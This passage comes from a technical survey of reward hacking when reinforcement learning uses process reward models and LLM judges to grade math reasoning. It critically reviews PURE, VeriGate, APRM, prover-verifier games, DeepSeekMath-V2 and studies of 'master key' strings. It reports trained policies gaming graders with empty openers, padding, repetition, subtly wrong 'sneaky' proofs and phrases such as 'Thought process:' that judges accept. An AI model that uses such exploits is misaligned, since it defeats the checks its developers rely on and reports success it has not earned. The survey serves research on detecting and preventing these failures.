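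On MATH, accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The corrections prevented the damage, but the PRM then improved on the correct-answer reward by less than one point. Simpler remedies did worse. A fixed penalty per step and a reward normalised by length both still favoured some repetitive solutions over correct ones. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, kept accuracy at 29.7% after two passes through the data, but it fell to 12.4% by the fifth.

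### Replacing the sum with the minimum

*Stop Summation* (2025) argues that summing step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. It illustrates this with a nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The paper's PRM gives negative scores to steps it rates as wrong.

| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under their method |
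|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plan | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, plan | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, plan | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The figures do not include the baseline that training subtracts. When step scores are summed, the positive credit reinforces the planning, and the negative credit discourages the whole solution, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM rated well. After many such updates, a policy may learn to plan and then stop.

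The researchers' method, PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning), values a response by its worst step. If step *w* has the lowest score among *n* steps, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

The worst step and the steps that led to it are penalized, while later steps are neither rewarded nor penalized. The return stays within the range of a single step score, regardless of the response's length.

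To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers keep the sum but rescale the scores first:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A lower temperature *T* puts more of the weight on the lowest score. The illustration uses *T* = 1, and the training runs used 0.1. Even at 0.1, the result is a weighted average, so padding can still raise it. The three-step solution from the worked example gets 0.74 and the padded version gets 0.79, whereas the exact minimum is 0.70 for both. Padding has almost no effect when one step scores far below the rest.

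The experiments used about 8,000 competition problems and a PRM trained on PRM800K. The update rule was similar to GRPO and compared each response with the average of the others. The experiments tested three rewards: the PRM alone, correct answers alone, and the PRM combined with correct answers for a random tenth of the problems. The following are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

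| Policy | Untrained | PRM only | Answers only | PRM plus a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

All of these runs that used the PRM took the minimum of the step scores. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and also rewarding correct answers did not prevent it. By step 80, the average had dropped to around 30%, well below the untrained model. The runs that used a PRM with the minimum needed about 30% as many training steps as the answers-only run to reach the same accuracy on a MATH test set.

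The comparison between sum and minimum is convincing because the difference is so large. The PRM-only scores need more caution because the researchers report the best checkpoint of each run, and someone without reference answers would not have known when to stop training. In the PRM-only run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reward hacking set in at step 270, and the PRM's reward went up while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Reward hacking also occurred in every other PRM-only experiment.

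The 53.3% is also less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 points of its five-point lead over the answers-only run come from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the two runs are less than one point apart. The smaller leads for the other two policies do not depend on AMC23 in this way.

### What the hacked policies wrote

*Stop Summation* includes examples of the hacked outputs. The policy trained on summed step scores wrote plans without solving the problems. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply and never calculated anything.

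Another exploit came from the baseline. In one version of the method, the researchers subtracted the average step score of the other responses from every step. A response with more steps therefore lost more than one with fewer steps, even if its worst step was just as good. The PRM's input was split into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and put everything into one step. One such response gave the median to the base of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 as √545, when the correct length is 30. The researchers removed this exploit by computing the baseline per token.

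The most common outcome with the PRM alone was a response with no solution steps. The policy wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty, and the PRM gave these responses high scores. Taking the minimum step score does not prevent this, as Tiwari and colleagues' run with a Qwen PRM also showed.

The researchers call this failure inevitable with current PRMs, which read from left to right and score each step with no information about whether anything follows. That may be too strong, because a PRM could also give a score after the marker that ends a response, and developers could train it to give a low one when there is no answer. The researchers suggest PRMs that write out their reasoning but did not test them.

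Their remedy was to mix in correct answers, and the run with answers for a tenth of the problems remained stable. It isn't obvious why so few were enough. Earning 1 point for a correct answer on a tenth of the problems adds 0.1 on average. In the worked example, that lifts a correct solution from 0.7 to 0.8, still below the 0.95 for an opening sentence. Either the PRM already scored good solutions close to its maximum, or the policy hadn't found the exploit by the end of the run.

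The balance between the PRM's scores and the reward for correct answers matters. In another run, the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores while still rewarding correct answers, and training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long, highly repetitive responses had begun to appear among those the verifier accepted. They received full reward because the verifier checked only the final answer. The researchers tried withholding the reward from responses flagged by a repetition detector, but the policy then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed.

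### Rewards that cancel out

The cancellation in Delta resembles an older idea, potential-based shaping, which dates from 1999. It adds a bonus to the original reward *R* for each move from one state to the next:

$$R'_t = R_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential *Φ* is any estimate of how promising a state is. In a reasoning task, the state is the problem plus the steps written so far. With *γ* = 1, the bonuses over a whole response telescope:

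$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential depends only on the problem. If every finished response also has the same final potential, such as zero, the bonuses add the same total to every response to that problem. They can guide learning at intermediate steps, but they can't make a wrong response score higher than a right one.

Delta doesn't meet this condition, since what remains after cancellation is the score of the first step, which the policy chooses. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose subtracting the response's average step score from each step:

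$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

The adjusted scores then always sum to zero. The example solution gets 0, −0.1 and +0.1, and the scores for its padded version and for the opening alone also sum to zero, so the verifier alone determines which response gets the most reward. A second method from the same work changes step scores only as much as needed to keep every wrong response below the best correct one.

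Forbes and colleagues checked this on about 84,000 stored responses to 5,750 questions, with each step labelled +1 or −1. Their figures imply that, among the responses with the highest total for their question, about 30% were wrong with the raw labels and about 21% with Delta. Some of these wrong responses may belong to questions with no correct stored response. Both new methods brought the figure to zero, which follows from how they are constructed. They did not train a policy in this test.

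The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which training may never reach. When the verifier rejects every response in a group, the adjusted step scores are still the only signal, and they can push the policy in a poor direction. If a training method gives each response a single total reward, the adjusted PRM contributes nothing. The guarantee also preserves whatever the verifier rewards, including its false positives.

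### Conditional rewards and updated PRMs

Zhang and colleagues also start from potential-based shaping, but they train a new kind of PRM for it. Their conditional reward model estimates *h*(*t*), the probability that step *t* is where the solution goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log\big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

Rewards of this kind are never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total unless it changes the estimates for other steps. The total is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct, which is the product of all the 1 − *h*(*t*). Lightman and colleagues used the same product to rank finished solutions, but here the PRM is trained to make the product match the outcome.

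The shaping theorem offers less protection here than the derivation suggests. The main experiments have no verifier reward whose ranking the theorem could preserve, and the final potential differs between responses. A short opening with a small *h* would still get a better total than a full solution. Any protection against this depends entirely on how well the model estimates *h*.

The policy trained with conditional rewards nonetheless avoided the drift into long, repetitive text and the falling accuracy seen in policies trained with ordinary PRMs. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy. The averages of their figures, in per cent, are as follows.

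| Reward | Without correct answers | With correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| PRIME | | 44.5 |
| Verifier alone | | 43.7 |

Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, which makes the averages noisy. On AIME 2024, the conditional model scored 43.3% without correct answers but 33.3% with them. That is a difference of three problems, and it is more likely due to chance than to the answers harming the model. Without correct answers, the model's lead over PURE is too large to come from a difference of that size on one benchmark.

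PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps updating the PRM while the policy trains. Gupta and Joshi cite its finding that a PRM fixed in advance loses accuracy as training continues. If a policy starts to write "Happy Birthday.", the verifier rejects those responses, and the next updates can teach the PRM to score them low. But the updates depend on the verifier, so PRIME doesn't work for problems without a checkable answer. Its average is less than one point higher than with the verifier alone.

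### Consulting the PRM only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only when the verifier rejects every response in a group. If the verifier accepts at least one, the method is ordinary GRPO.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several rewards, using the Qwen PRM that Tiwari and colleagues had tested. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, and AMC contains competition problems. All figures are percentage accuracies.

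| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| Product of PRM scores | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all attempts fail | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every problem | 67.70 | 34.00 | 7.23 |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |

The figures 71.11 and 31.16 come from two separate runs, although Gupta and Joshi print an arrow between them. The third row is the most informative because it uses the same PRM and the same product as the second, but restricts the product to failed groups. That restriction was enough to restore accuracy on GSM8K.

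The collapse did not occur in every setup. With a 7B policy, the product reward reached 92.00% on GSM8K, against 92.33% for the verifier alone. Agrawal and colleagues trained that policy through a small set of added parameters, which may have limited its drift, so the policy's size isn't the only possible explanation. The 1.5B policy also avoided collapse when they trained it only on MATH problems it had repeatedly failed. With that training set, the product reward reached 64.52% on GSM8K, against 49.43% for the verifier alone.

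Even so, the policy exploited the PRM in the experiments on hard problems. Its responses averaged 0.51 on the Qwen PRM used for training but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's PRM, while VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14. VeriGate's scores carried over better to the other PRM, but it got no more answers right, and both policies solved under 2% of the problems.

When VeriGate uses the PRM, it credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then normalises these sums across the group. Suppose the verifier rejects both the three-step solution and its padded version from the worked example. The first step gets an advantage of −0.47 in the short solution and +1.77 in the padded one, while the last step gets −1.22 in both. Padding therefore still raises the advantage of the first step, and the update discourages the final steps.

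Agrawal and colleagues prove that these advantages don't change if every sum in a group is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. They present this as a defence against stock phrases that raise every score. But a phrase that adds 0.1 to each step's score adds 0.8 to the sum at the first of eight steps and 0.1 at the last, so the proof doesn't cover it. GRPO applied to a product of scores also ignores any uniform shift in the final rewards.

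Most of the protection therefore comes from using the PRM only on groups where every attempt failed, and this protection weakens as problems get harder. Before training, the 1.5B policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems and on 82.9% of a harder set, so the PRM would supply the reward for most problems in the harder set. If the PRM's rewards made the policy worse, more groups would fail completely, and the PRM would then supply the reward for even more of the training.

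## Training a model to write errors that a grader accepts

Developers can improve a PRM by training a second model to write wrong steps that the PRM accepts, then training the PRM to reject them. Clip, PURE and VeriGate change only how developers use the PRM's scores. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) introduced a method of the first kind called APRM (Adversarially Trained PRMs). APRM targets complete, fluent steps that look rigorous but contain a mistake, which is a different problem from openers and padding.

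### Corrupting one step at a time

Two models, a generator and a PRM, play against each other, and both start from Llama-3.1-8B. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution in the MATH training set. The PRM gets the question, the solution so far and the rewritten step, and classifies the step as correct or incorrect. A separate program checks whether the rewritten step is wrong, and the payoffs depend on the result.

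| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's payoff | PRM's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | rejects | −1 | −1 |

The generator receives −1 for a step that is still correct, so even an error that the PRM catches earns a higher reward than no error. If the reward depended only on acceptance, the generator could copy every step unchanged, and a good PRM would accept them all.

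Juneja and colleagues train the generator and the PRM in turns, updating one five times while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's training data is original, correct steps, so a PRM that rejected everything would average zero. The other half is wrong steps from the current generator and earlier versions of it. The older steps are there so that the PRM doesn't forget errors it has already learned to detect.

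Both models learn by Proximal Policy Optimization, with a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. Two models that keep adapting to each other can go round in circles, so the method changes the update rule:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big)$$

Here *z* stands for the parameters of both models, *F* for the gradients of their losses and *η* for the learning rate. Each update takes a double step along the current gradient and reverses one step along the previous gradient, which damps the circling.

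The paper includes a proof that this rule converges quickly to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that penalising each player separately makes the whole game well behaved. When the payoffs don't sum to zero, that is true only if the penalties outweigh the players' effects on each other's incentives, and penalty weights of 0.01 look too small to guarantee this when payoffs are as large as 1. Given this gap, and a footnote in which the paper disclaims having found the equilibrium, the support for the method comes from its experiments.

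One of the examples concerns a die numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. What is the probability of a 2 on the second roll? After 500 training steps, the generator's corruption was a miscount, with "three odd numbers 1, 3". After 1,000 steps, it doubled every number on the die instead of only the odd ones. After 3,000 steps, it worked out both cases correctly, 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, and then took the plain average, 1/4. But an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the answer is

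$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{2}{9}$$

The arithmetic in the last corruption has no mistakes in it, so a PRM has to understand the problem to reject the step.

The program confirms the error without using a large language model to judge the step. It first checks that the new step resembles the original, which means it must be between half and twice as long, moderately similar in meaning, and within a normalised edit distance of 0.35. It then uses algebra software to test whether the expressions in the two steps are still equal, evaluates both at sample values, and looks for illegal operations, unmet theorem conditions and inconsistent units.

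This check mostly measures how far a step departs from the original, so it could mark a valid step as wrong for taking another route. The formula as written also appears to require every test to flag a step, but Juneja and colleagues can't have applied it that way, because the miscounted die involves no units. The corruption with the plain average is so much longer than the original step that the extra characters alone bring the edit distance to about 0.44 of the longer text's length. Either the real filter was looser than described or the example started from a different step. Juneja and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the program, so the share of mislabelled steps in the PRM's training data is unknown.

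### Results with the hardened PRM

The study measures step-error detection only on a subset of the PRM800K test set. APRM had the highest accuracy, precision and recall, but the results appear in a bar chart without numbers. Juneja and colleagues did not use ProcessBench or PRMBench, which would have allowed a comparison with the Qwen and Skywork PRMs.

Most of the evidence comes from using the PRM to guide four fixed models, which could sample up to five versions of each step. The main baseline was ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained on labels from a tree search. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over it on five mathematics benchmarks, but a plain average of their individual scores gives a gain of 2.3 points.

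The largest discrepancy is for Gemma-3-27B, where the printed averages are 72.6% for ReST-MCTS and 85.2% for APRM. The two differ by at most 6.4 points on any individual benchmark, so no weighting can produce an average gap of 12.6 points. The unweighted averages are 79.9% and 81.8%. The 72.6% figure is the main support for the claim that PRMs trained on fixed data can lose their value as solvers get larger. With the unweighted averages, the ReST-MCTS PRM beats a prompting method called Tree of Thoughts by 1.3 points on the 12B Gemma model and by 2.2 points on the 27B one, so its advantage doesn't shrink with the larger model.

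The results on SciBench, a set of university science problems, also need independent confirmation. With Gemma-3-12B, APRM's relative gain over ReST-MCTS is 3% to 4% in all ten subjects. Separate sets of problems would rarely give such a uniform gain. Tree of Thoughts beat both PRMs there.

APRM needed the special update rule and the bonus for varied output as well as the adversarial errors. Without the rule and the bonus, its average with GPT-OSS-20B on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 84.7% to 77.9%, below the 81.3% that ReST-MCTS reached.

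Juneja and colleagues tested the hardened PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning by training Gemma-3-12B on MATH with GRPO, adding the PRM's scores to a reward for correct answers. JEEBench has questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. All figures are percentage accuracies.

| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Correct answers only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
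| Correct answers and ReST-MCTS PRM | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Correct answers and APRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

The first row matches the scores reported elsewhere in the study for a vote among five answers, so it may not be comparable with the other rows. APRM has a substantial lead over the other trained models.

But this experiment provides little evidence about reward hacking. The PRM part of the reward was the sum of all step scores, which led to padding and collapse in other studies, yet here the unhardened ReST-MCTS PRM also improved the policy. Training apparently didn't optimize hard enough against the PRM to expose an ordinary PRM's weaknesses, so the experiment can't show that adversarial training removes them. Juneja and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, with a KL penalty, which may have limited the policy's drift. They don't report response lengths or how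 the reward compared with an oracle reward during training.

### Sneaky provers and retrained verifiers

An earlier experiment at OpenAI tested more directly whether a verifier could be fooled. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one large model to play two roles on school word problems. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that a small verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The sneaky prover was prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Every problem had a reference answer, so the researchers didn't need a special program to confirm that a solution was wrong.

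The reward depends on *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch:

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the correctness fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A sneaky solution that scores 0.8 above average receives a reward of 0.8 if its answer is wrong and −0.8 if its answer is right. An unconvincing solution receives −1 either way.

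Each round began by training a new verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training solutions, half correct and half wrong, came from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds. New provers then trained against this verifier. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones.

Its errors also became more subtle. In one problem from the fourth round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution adds the areas correctly, but then gives 1150/400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100. The quotient is actually 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate should pay $75.

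Kirchner and colleagues tested each verifier by training separate attackers against it. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 training steps after the first round. With a thousandth, the verifier remained exploitable until the fifth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily, although poorly chosen training settings could also be the reason.

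Human checkers became less accurate on the sneaky solutions from round to round, but this result comes from a flawed pilot. Ten people had a minute to judge each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice may have hidden part of the decline, and fatigue or carelessness may have exaggerated it. GPT-4's ratings of short passages support the trend, because the average passage in a sneaky solution became more valid while the worst stayed clearly wrong.

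In a larger study, 75 checkers reviewed the helpful solutions in a randomised order with a 45-second limit. The checkers became faster and more accurate over the rounds. They did worse on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers, whose later solutions were largely unintelligible. But that model solved more problems than the helpful prover, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding the tax by training one model to solve the problem and another to translate its solution into a form that a verifier can check.

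### Stronger solvers and harder errors

Models also write convincing wrong solutions without being rewarded for it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then each judge solutions from all 15 without seeing the reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covered only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty probably explain little of the drop. This paper is the source of the decline that Gupta and Joshi cite.

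Zhou and colleagues explain that weak solvers make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, than strong solvers do. A strong solver that overlooks a case early on tends to carry the mistake through consistently, which leaves no contradiction for a verifier to find. On solutions by strong solvers, filtering with GPT-4o improved accuracy only slightly more than filtering with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

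Some of the missed errors may be correct answers that the grading software marked wrong. These make up a larger share of a strong solver's apparent mistakes because it makes few real ones. If a solver answers 95 of 100 problems correctly and the software wrongly fails one of those answers, one in six of the solutions marked wrong is correct. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem with a second check by a language model, and mislabeling seems unlikely to explain most of the fall from 68% to 17%.

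All 15 models were fixed, and none had trained against a verifier. In reinforcement learning, detection could fall faster, because each update reinforces the wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. It could also fall more slowly, because a model may change less over a few thousand updates than an 8B Llama model differs from a 32B Qwen model. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, nobody has measured this directly in training.

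### Grading proofs without an answer key

Verifiers for proofs in ordinary language usually have no reference answer to compare against, because the theorem already states the conclusion and only the reasoning needs checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a verifier and used it to reward a prover. They collected 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of competitions, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, sound proofs with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs scored 0.

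The verifier writes an analysis of the proof's faults and then gives a score *s′*. In the first version of the training, an analysis in the right format earned

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where *s* is the mathematicians' score. This reward has a loophole, and here the verifier is the model that can exploit it. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because of a gap in its fourth step. A verifier that invents a mistake in the second step and also arrives at 0.5 earns the full reward. A prover that relied on such criticism would repair the wrong step.

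Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model on these ratings to judge whether the faults an analysis reports exist and justify its score. They call this meta-verification. The verifier's reward became the product of the format check, the score reward and the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented criticism lowers the reward even when the score is right. On held-out proofs, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the same meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and part of the reward, so some of the rise could be reward hacking. New ratings by mathematicians would have been a better test.

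The prover must also grade its own proof in a written self-analysis. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a reward for the self-analysis. If the self-analysis is otherwise faultless, the possibilities include the following.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
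| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover earns a higher reward for admitting a fault only when the verifier has also found it. If the verifier gives a wrong proof full marks, a prover that admits the fault gets at most 0.88, while one that claims success can get 1.

As the prover improves, it writes proofs whose faults the verifier may miss in a single pass. Shao and colleagues therefore use more computation to label a proof than to produce an ordinary verdict. They generate many analyses of each new proof, and for each analysis that reports a fault, they run the meta-verifier several times to check whether the fault is real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets a 1. They discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians. The verifier then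 trains on these labels and learns to find in one pass faults that previously took many. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

The benefit can be large. If one analysis has a 17% chance of finding a fault, 16 independent ones have a 95% chance that at least one finds it:

$$1 - 0.83^{16} \approx 0.95$$

But repeated analyses by one model are not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes, and samples from a single verifier probably overlap even more. If the verifier can't recognise some kind of fault, every analysis will miss it, a proof with that fault will get a 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept it. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figures.

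The best evidence against widespread reward hacking is the final performance, because mathematicians graded it. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. A prover that had only learned to write proofs its verifier accepts could not have done this. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues kept refining a pool of candidate proofs until one passed all 64 checks or they reached the limit of 16 rounds, so these results don't show how often the verifier was wrong about an ordinary proof during training. The study's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems is weaker evidence, because the final verifier from DeepSeekMath-V2's own training graded the proofs.

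### Whether an adversary finds the errors a policy would find

Adversarial training protects a grader against a policy only if the adversary writes the kinds of errors that the policy would otherwise discover. Their rewards only partly overlap, because the adversary earns its full reward only for text that is both wrong and accepted, while the policy earns reward for any accepted text and drifts towards whichever kind it can most easily learn to produce.

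Kirchner and colleagues tested whether verifiers trained against one kind of attacker also resist another. One of their provers had no assigned role and earned reward only for a high verifier score, as an ordinary policy would. Verifiers trained on sneaky solutions also became harder for this prover to exploit. Verifiers trained on the role-free prover's output became more robust against sneaky provers in some rounds but not in others. This suggests that training against a deliberate adversary protects a verifier from a wider range of attacks, at least on school problems with a known answer.

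A verifier trained against an adversary can also learn to predict correctness from writing style, without checking the mathematics. In the first round, the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote so differently that a tiny classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. Their styles became hard to distinguish in later rounds with the reward described above, but stayed distinct with an alternative reward. With that alternative, the sneaky prover's task also did not consistently get harder. APRM may have the same problem, because the correct half of the PRM's data comes from the original MATH solutions and the wrong half from a language model. The similarity filters reduce the difference in style but may not remove it.

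An adversary can only protect against errors it manages to write. Juneja and colleagues found that their PRM often accepted theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, and suspect that the generator rarely produced such errors. One solution applied the alternating series test to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt{n}\rfloor}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

whose signs change in longer and longer runs instead of at every term. The PRM missed the error. Juneja and colleagues' own comment, that the series converges conditionally, is also wrong. Each run of equal signs adds or subtracts about 2, so the series never settles.

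APRM is less suited to training a PRM against the crude exploits that policies have found. Its generator rewrites one step at a time, and its output must stay close to the original in length and meaning, so it can't replace a calculation with a reasoning opener or stop before the answer. The same limits rule out the token strings that Tiwari and colleagues found by gradient search. To teach the PRM to reject a response that contains no solution, developers would have to add such responses to the training data. By contrast, Kirchner and colleagues' provers wrote whole solutions and found some of the crude exploits. Against the smallest verifier, one prover filled its solution with sentences about defining "some useful concepts", much like a long reasoning opener. A later verifier can learn from such text.

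## Empty answers that LLM judges mark as correct

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many LLM judges mark a reasoning opener as correct even when they have the reference answer. The opener should be easy for these judges to reject, because they only have to check whether it contains an answer, whereas a PRM checks for errors and the opener has none. The researchers discovered the problem because one of their own training runs failed.

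The policy in that run was Qwen2.5-7B, which trained on 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset and generated four responses to each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was about ten times the size of the policy and compared every response with the reference answer. The update rule was REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than GRPO, with normalised rewards and a KL penalty.

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply despite the penalty on it. Zhao and colleagues plot the run next to one that did not collapse, but they don't explain why only one run collapsed.

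They then read the policy's outputs. On 5,000 separate questions, 94.26% of the outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:". Another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the thirteen openers in their list make up 99.2% of the outputs. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct, so the problem was visible in the drop in response length but not in the reward.

### The judge's inputs and the ten test responses

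The judge in this setup is a function of three inputs:

$$J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

Here *q* is the question, *a\** the reference answer and *o* the policy's response. The reward is 1 for YES and 0 for NO.

The standard prompt tells the judge to compare only the final answer with the reference answer, and to output NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A judge that accepts "Thought process:" violates that second instruction. The prompt also forbids any explanation, so the general-purpose models write no reasoning before the verdict. Zhao and colleagues still call all their judges generative because the model generates the verdict as a word.

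To find out how common the problem was, the researchers replaced the policy's response with one of ten fixed strings. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and words for "solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers call these strings "master keys" because the same string works on many unrelated questions.

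The questions came from five datasets, which together contain 18,252 questions. Three of the datasets are mathematical: GSM8K, MATH and a set of 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. Multi-subject RLVR has factual and commonsense questions, and NaturalReasoning has open-ended ones whose reference answers can be long. No test string answers any of the questions, so every YES is a false positive.

| Judge | Average rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Where the highest rate occurred |
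|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

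The highest acceptance rates matter more for training than the averages, because a policy can exploit a judge with a single string that works, and an average can hide that string. On AIME problems, General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to compare answers, accepted "Solution" 0.1% of the time and "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Claude 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on Multi-subject RLVR but 28.2% on AIME. o1 accepted 17.6% on GSM8K but 0.4% on AIME, although both are mathematics datasets. A developer who had tested o1 only on AIME would have wrongly concluded that it almost never accepts empty responses.

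Ordinary tests of accuracy don't reveal the problem either. Five of the researchers graded 500 real responses by hand, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with their majority verdicts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-72B also gave the right verdict on 94.3% of VerifyBench, a public test of judges that have reference answers. The solutions in such tests are attempts at the problem, so a judge that compares answers very well can score highly and still fail on responses that contain no answer.

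A list of forbidden phrases would not solve this, because other sentences like them can also work. Zhao and colleagues searched automatically for sentences similar to their openers, and GPT-4o marked one that the search found, "Let's do this step by step.", as correct on half of GSM8K.

### Tests of newer judges

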